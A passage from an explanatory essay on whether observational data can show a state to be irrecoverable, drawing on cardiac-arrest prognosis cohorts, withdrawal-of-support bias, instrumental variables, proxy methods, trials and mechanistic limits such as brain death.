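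In ProNeCA, a study at 13 Italian hospitals, doctors continued life support for everyone except patients who were brain-dead. Scarpino, Lolli and colleagues analysed 210 patients who were still in a coma three days after their hearts restarted, and six months later 46 of them had recovered well enough to live independently (*Does a combination of ≥2 abnormal tests vs. the ERC-ESICM stepwise algorithm*, 2021). In the Korean Hypothermia Network's registry, doctors withdrew support from only 12 of 1,373 patients. Youn, Park and colleagues followed 660 of these patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day, and 108 of them recovered (*External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, 2022).

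Both papers tested rules for predicting a poor outcome. A 2015 European guideline accepted a single strong sign, such as pupils that do not react to light. The 2020 version requires at least two signs. The signs include absent eye reflexes, a severely abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity (EEG), extensive damage on a brain scan, and an absent N20, the brain's normal response about 20 milliseconds after an electrical pulse to a nerve at the wrist. In *Prediction of good functional outcome decreases diagnostic uncertainty in unconscious survivors* (2025), Lagebrant, Sandroni and colleagues pooled patients from both cohorts and two large trials.

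| Patients and rule | False positive rate (95% interval) | Recoveries among patients with a poor prediction | Upper limit on their chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2015 guideline | 7% (1–18%) | 3 of 107 | 7.1% |
| Italy, two or more signs | 0% (0–8%) | 0 of 80 | 3.7% |
| Korea, two or more signs | 0% (0–3.4%) | 0 of about 320 | 0.9% |
| Four studies pooled, two or more signs | 0.4% (0.1–1.0%) | 4 of 874 | 1.0% |

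The false positive rate is the share of recovered patients for whom the rule had predicted a poor outcome. Showing that a state is irrecoverable requires instead the share of patients with a poor prediction who recovered. The last column gives a 95% upper limit on that share, calculated from the counts as in the rule of three. Only the Korean limit is clearly below a 1% threshold.

The pooled figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The two trials allowed doctors to withdraw support after 96 or 108 hours, so some of the 870 correct predictions may have been self-confirming. Lagebrant and colleagues attribute three of the four errors to misclassified test results. The fourth patient's eye reflexes were absent on day 4 but had returned by hour 172, when the doctors no longer suspected lingering sedation. Another five patients with at least two signs survived with severe disabilities.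 If they also count as recoveries, about 1% of the patients predicted to have a poor outcome recovered.

Some combinations of signs also rest on much less data than the overall figures. In the Korean data, the interval for the false positive rate of an absent N20 plus high levels of a protein that damaged nerve cells release runs from 0% to 30.8%. Zero errors among ten recovered patients would give the same interval.

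Researchers sometimes imitate such a cohort by leaving out patients from whom doctors withdrew support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* did this at eight German hospitals and found no false positives with two or more signs among the remaining 101 patients. But where withdrawal is common, the patients who stay on support may be those for whom someone saw a reason to continue. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* (Rohaut, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) reports that no patient with a poor prognosis at a Paris unit had a favourable outcome after a year. Doctors had decided to withdraw support from 60.8% of these patients, and Rohaut and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out withdrawals does not fully remove the bias.

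The Berlin hospital that reported no unexpected late recoveries had followed patients who left intensive care still unconscious. In *Unresponsive wakefulness or coma after cardiac arrest*, the follow-up behind that report, Petzinka, Endisch and colleagues (2018) traced 63 of 89 such patients. Two had improved beyond unresponsive wakefulness, a condition in which the eyes open but there are no signs of awareness. Because 26 patients were untraced, the true share who improved could be anywhere from 2% to 31%. In the hospital's EEG study, *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, a 67-year-old woman had an almost flat EEG four and a half days after her continuous sedation stopped, yet she recovered. The false positive rate for an almost flat EEG was 1%, with an interval of 0% to 9%.

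### Care after a poor prognosis

Patients who stay on life support may still receive less care once doctors think they can't recover. In ProNeCA, the treating doctors knew the test results. Patients who stayed unconscious for at least a week after sedation ended went to a rehabilitation unit if they had an N20, and to long-term care if they did not. All 71 patients without an N20 had a poor outcome, but the study can't show whether rehabilitation would have helped any of them.

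The Korean doctors also knew the results. They kept the ventilators running, but they may have been slower to start dialysis or treat a new infection in a patient they thought could not recover. So these cohorts measure recovery under one more behaviour policy and do not give an upper bound on the recovery probability under the best policy. An analyst who applies the cohorts' results to another hospital must also assume that its patients are similar. The cohorts provide no evidence about sepsis.

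### Chance differences between doctors

The duty rota can serve as an instrument if patients arrive regardless of who is working and doctors differ in the treatments they choose.

Suppose two consultants take turns and see patients in the same state. The first withdraws support from 60% of them and the second from 90%. Of the first consultant's patients, 6% recover, compared with 3% of the second's. Dividing the difference in recoveries by the difference in continued support gives

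$$\frac{6\% - 3\%}{40\% - 10\%} = 10\%$$

Continued support therefore saves 10% of the patients whom the first consultant would keep on support and the second would not. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist named this kind of result the *local average treatment effect* in 1994. The analyst doesn't need to know who was frail, but the two consultants must have similar patients, their care must differ only in how often they withdraw support, and the first must keep on support every patient the second would.

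The 10% applies only to patients whose treatment depends on who is on duty. Both consultants withdraw support from the other 60%, so the log has no data on how those patients would do if support continued. Continuing support for everyone would save between 6% of all patients, if none of that 60% could recover, and 66%, if all of them could. An instrument is therefore least useful for patients whom every doctor considers unable to recover, because their treatment is the same whichever doctor they get.

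Treatment often varies more between hospitals than between colleagues, but patients are not assigned to hospitals at random. In ProNeCA, 26% of patients were conscious after six months, while in Mannheim 13% of those with a completed assessment left hospital in a better state than unresponsive wakefulness. The whole gap can't be attributed to continued support, because the studies measured outcomes at different times and 30% of Mannheim's patients had end-stage kidney failure or were on dialysis.

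### Two rough signs of frailty

*Proximal* methods use proxies, which are imperfect measurements of the hidden factor. In the earlier example of 500 robust and 500 frail patients, surgery saves half of the robust patients and none of the frail ones. Suppose surgeons now operate on 20% of the robust patients and 80% of the frail ones. The recorded success rate is then 10%, although operating on everyone would save 25%.

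The log does not record frailty, but it contains two rough signs of it. Before admission, 80% of robust patients and 20% of frail ones lived independently. A scan shows good muscle mass in 90% of robust patients and 30% of frail ones.

| Group | Patients | Good muscle mass | Recovery with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had surgery, lived independently | 160 | 60% | 25% |
| Had surgery, needed help at home | 340 | 34% | 3% |
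| Everyone | 1,000 | 60% | To be estimated |

A group with more robust patients has both more good muscle mass and more recoveries after surgery. The first two rows therefore fix a straight line that links muscle mass to recovery. Good muscle mass is as common in the whole population as in the first row, so surgery for everyone would save 25%. The analyst gets the right answer without learning which patients are robust. Four conditions must hold:

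- Living independently has no effect of its own on recovery, apart from its link with frailty.
- Muscle mass did not influence the surgeons except through frailty, and surgery did not change it.
- Each sign has at least as many distinct values as there are hidden kinds of patient, and varies enough with the hidden factor to separate them.
- Surgeons operated on some patients of every hidden kind.

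The last condition fails in the original example, where surgeons never operated on robust patients. Everyone who had surgery was frail, so 30% have good muscle mass in both surgical groups and no line can be drawn. The analyst gets a warning, because the two signs are unrelated among patients who had surgery. If surgeons operated on 1% of the robust patients and 99% of the frail, the shares with good muscle mass would be 32% and 30%, too close to estimate the line reliably from 500 operations. If the conditions hold and nobody recovered after surgery, the line is flat and the estimate is zero for everyone. As with a finite Λ, that zero depends on assuming that no hidden group always went without surgery.

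Tennenholtz, Shalit and Mannor (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, extended the idea to sequences of decisions. They use successive observations of a patient as proxies for the hidden state. For each action $a$ at each step $i$, the analyst builds a matrix of the probabilities

$$P(o_i \mid a_i = a,\; o_{i-1})$$

where $o_i$ is the observation at step $i$. The method requires every such matrix to be invertible, which means that different earlier observations must lead to sufficiently different later ones. There must also be at least as many possible observations as hidden states. If the observations were the 713 clusters of ICU-Sepsis, each matrix would have 508,369 entries, while the whole log contains only about 220,000 four-hour blocks.

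Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method on synthetic medical data. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their own proxy-adjusted method earned 65% more reward under confounding, also in simulation. Researchers can design a simulation so that the conditions hold, but a hospital analyst has to argue that most of them do.

### Trials, and the states nobody will test

In a randomised trial, chance decides the treatment, so no hidden factor can influence the choice. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* describes a trial that will randomly assign 3,500 patients to fever control with or without a cooling device. It is part of a larger trial that also randomises patients to deep or minimal sedation and to a higher or lower blood-pressure target, which makes eight combinations.

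Suppose 5% of the patients, or 175, are already in a flagged state when they enrol, and all of them die. With about 88 patients in each fever group, the upper limit on recovery is 3.4% both with and without the device. For each of the eight combinations, with about 22 patients, the limit is 13%. Even a large trial therefore gives loose limits for a rare state. Doctors also follow local practice for everything the trial does not randomise.

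Trials can also require doctors to wait before they withdraw support, and the length of the wait matters. *Late Awakening Is Common in Settings Without Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy* reports that 477 patients in the Korean registry regained consciousness, 116 of them at least 72 hours after doctors finished rewarming them from cooling treatment. Of these late wakers, 78 recovered well. Cooling normally lasts at least 24 hours, so they woke more than 96 hours after the arrest, when the shorter of the two waits in the pooled trials would have ended. Doctors in those trials might still have continued support, because withdrawal also required strong signs of a poor outcome.

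The most direct test would randomise patients with a hopeless prognosis to continued support or withdrawal. Such a trial is ethical only if doctors are unsure which is better. Doctors who are sure a patient cannot recover will see continued treatment as a harm, while those who think the patient has a real chance cannot withdraw support at random. When everyone considers a state hopeless, we may therefore never find out whether patients could recover from it, because that belief prevents the trial that could correct it.

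An experiment is easier to justify when the untried treatment has few side effects, since a patient whom doctors consider beyond recovery risks little by trying it. Experiments are also easier outside medicine. For example, a programmer can restart a simulation from a suspected dead end, and an ecologist can run many copies of a population.

### Limits that cover every action

If a condition blocks recovery and no available action can remove it, like the odd-or-even property in the sliding puzzle, then none of the available actions can lead to recovery, including those nobody tried. Counting failures can't establish this because it can rule out only the actions that someone tried.

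The car at point B gives a simple case. Suppose it travels at 30 metres per second and has to move two metres sideways to miss the obstacle. Its tyres can change its velocity by at most 8 metres per second each second, in any direction. Stopping takes

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{30^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 56 \text{ metres}$$

while swerving takes about 21 metres. With 40 metres left, braking fails but swerving works, even if no driver in the log ever swerved. With 15 metres left, the car reaches the obstacle within 0.54 seconds even under full braking. In that time, the tyres can move it sideways by at most

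$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 \times 0.54^2 \approx 1.2 \text{ metres}$$

so no use of the brakes and steering wheel can avoid a collision. This conclusion needs no crash records and covers every policy, including those that use hidden information. It does depend on the figure for the tyres' grip, which an engineer can measure separately.

The closest medical equivalent is brain death (death by neurological criteria), the permanent loss of brain function, including the ability to breathe. Brain cells die when they go without blood for long enough, and no drug or operation can revive them. The patient cannot recover without them. The ProNeCA doctors relied on this reasoning when they made brain death the only exception to continued treatment.

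The argument depends on a correct diagnosis, and sedatives can suppress the reflexes used to make it. Youn and colleagues cite advice from the World Brain Death Project to wait for five half-lives of the slowest drug before examining the patient, by which time about 3% of the drug remains. The wait for propofol, a common sedative, is up to a day. The patient whose reflexes returned by hour 172 shows that absent reflexes alone do not prove that brain cells are dead.

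An absent N20, which suggests that signals no longer reach the brain's surface, is a harder case. Many doctors have taken it as proof that a patient will never wake. *Cerebral hypoxia, missing cortical somatosensory evoked potentials and recovery of consciousness* describes a 25-year-old architect who had no such response after a cardiac arrest but later regained consciousness. *SSEP retains its value as predictor of poor outcome following cardiac arrest* disputes 14 reported exceptions on the grounds that the information about each patient is flawed. Scarpino and colleagues also mention a study whose three apparent exceptions came from misreading noisy recordings. A single genuine exception would show that recovery is possible without an N20. Even if every reported exception is a mistake, the sign is strong statistical evidence, but nobody has shown that it rules out recovery under every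 possible treatment.

A mechanistic claim must also specify which actions count as available. Before mechanical ventilators, a patient who permanently lost the ability to breathe would die whatever the doctors did. Today, very low blood pressure with failing kidneys is not enough to show that a patient is irrecoverable, because drugs can raise the pressure and dialysis can replace some kidney function.

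### Six sources on the Mannheim patients

The 116 patients in Mannheim show how much each source can contribute. The trial in the table is hypothetical.

| Source | Chance of recovery for these patients | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mannheim's own log | 0% to 97% with continued support | Support ended early for 113 of the 116 |
| Korean cohort | At most 0.9% with continued support | Patients may differ, and care may have been less intensive |
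| Differences between Mannheim's doctors | No limit if all of them would withdraw support | Covers only patients about whom doctors disagree |
| Proxies for frailty | No usable limit | Almost no similar patients stayed on support |
| Trial in which 100 similar patients receive a new treatment and all die | At most 3% with that treatment | Covers no other treatment |
| Neurological criteria for death | Zero with any current treatment | Applies only to patients who are brain-dead |

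The Korean cohort helps most because it includes similar patients who stayed on support, and the Mannheim log has no such patients. The match is imperfect because Mannheim's guideline generally required three signs of a poor prognosis. Fewer than 320 Korean patients would meet that standard, so the limit for them would be higher than 0.9%. Expert review of the 113 withdrawals could also narrow the first row, though the experts would have learned from similar deaths. For a patient who is not brain-dead, none of the six sources can show that no untried treatment would work.
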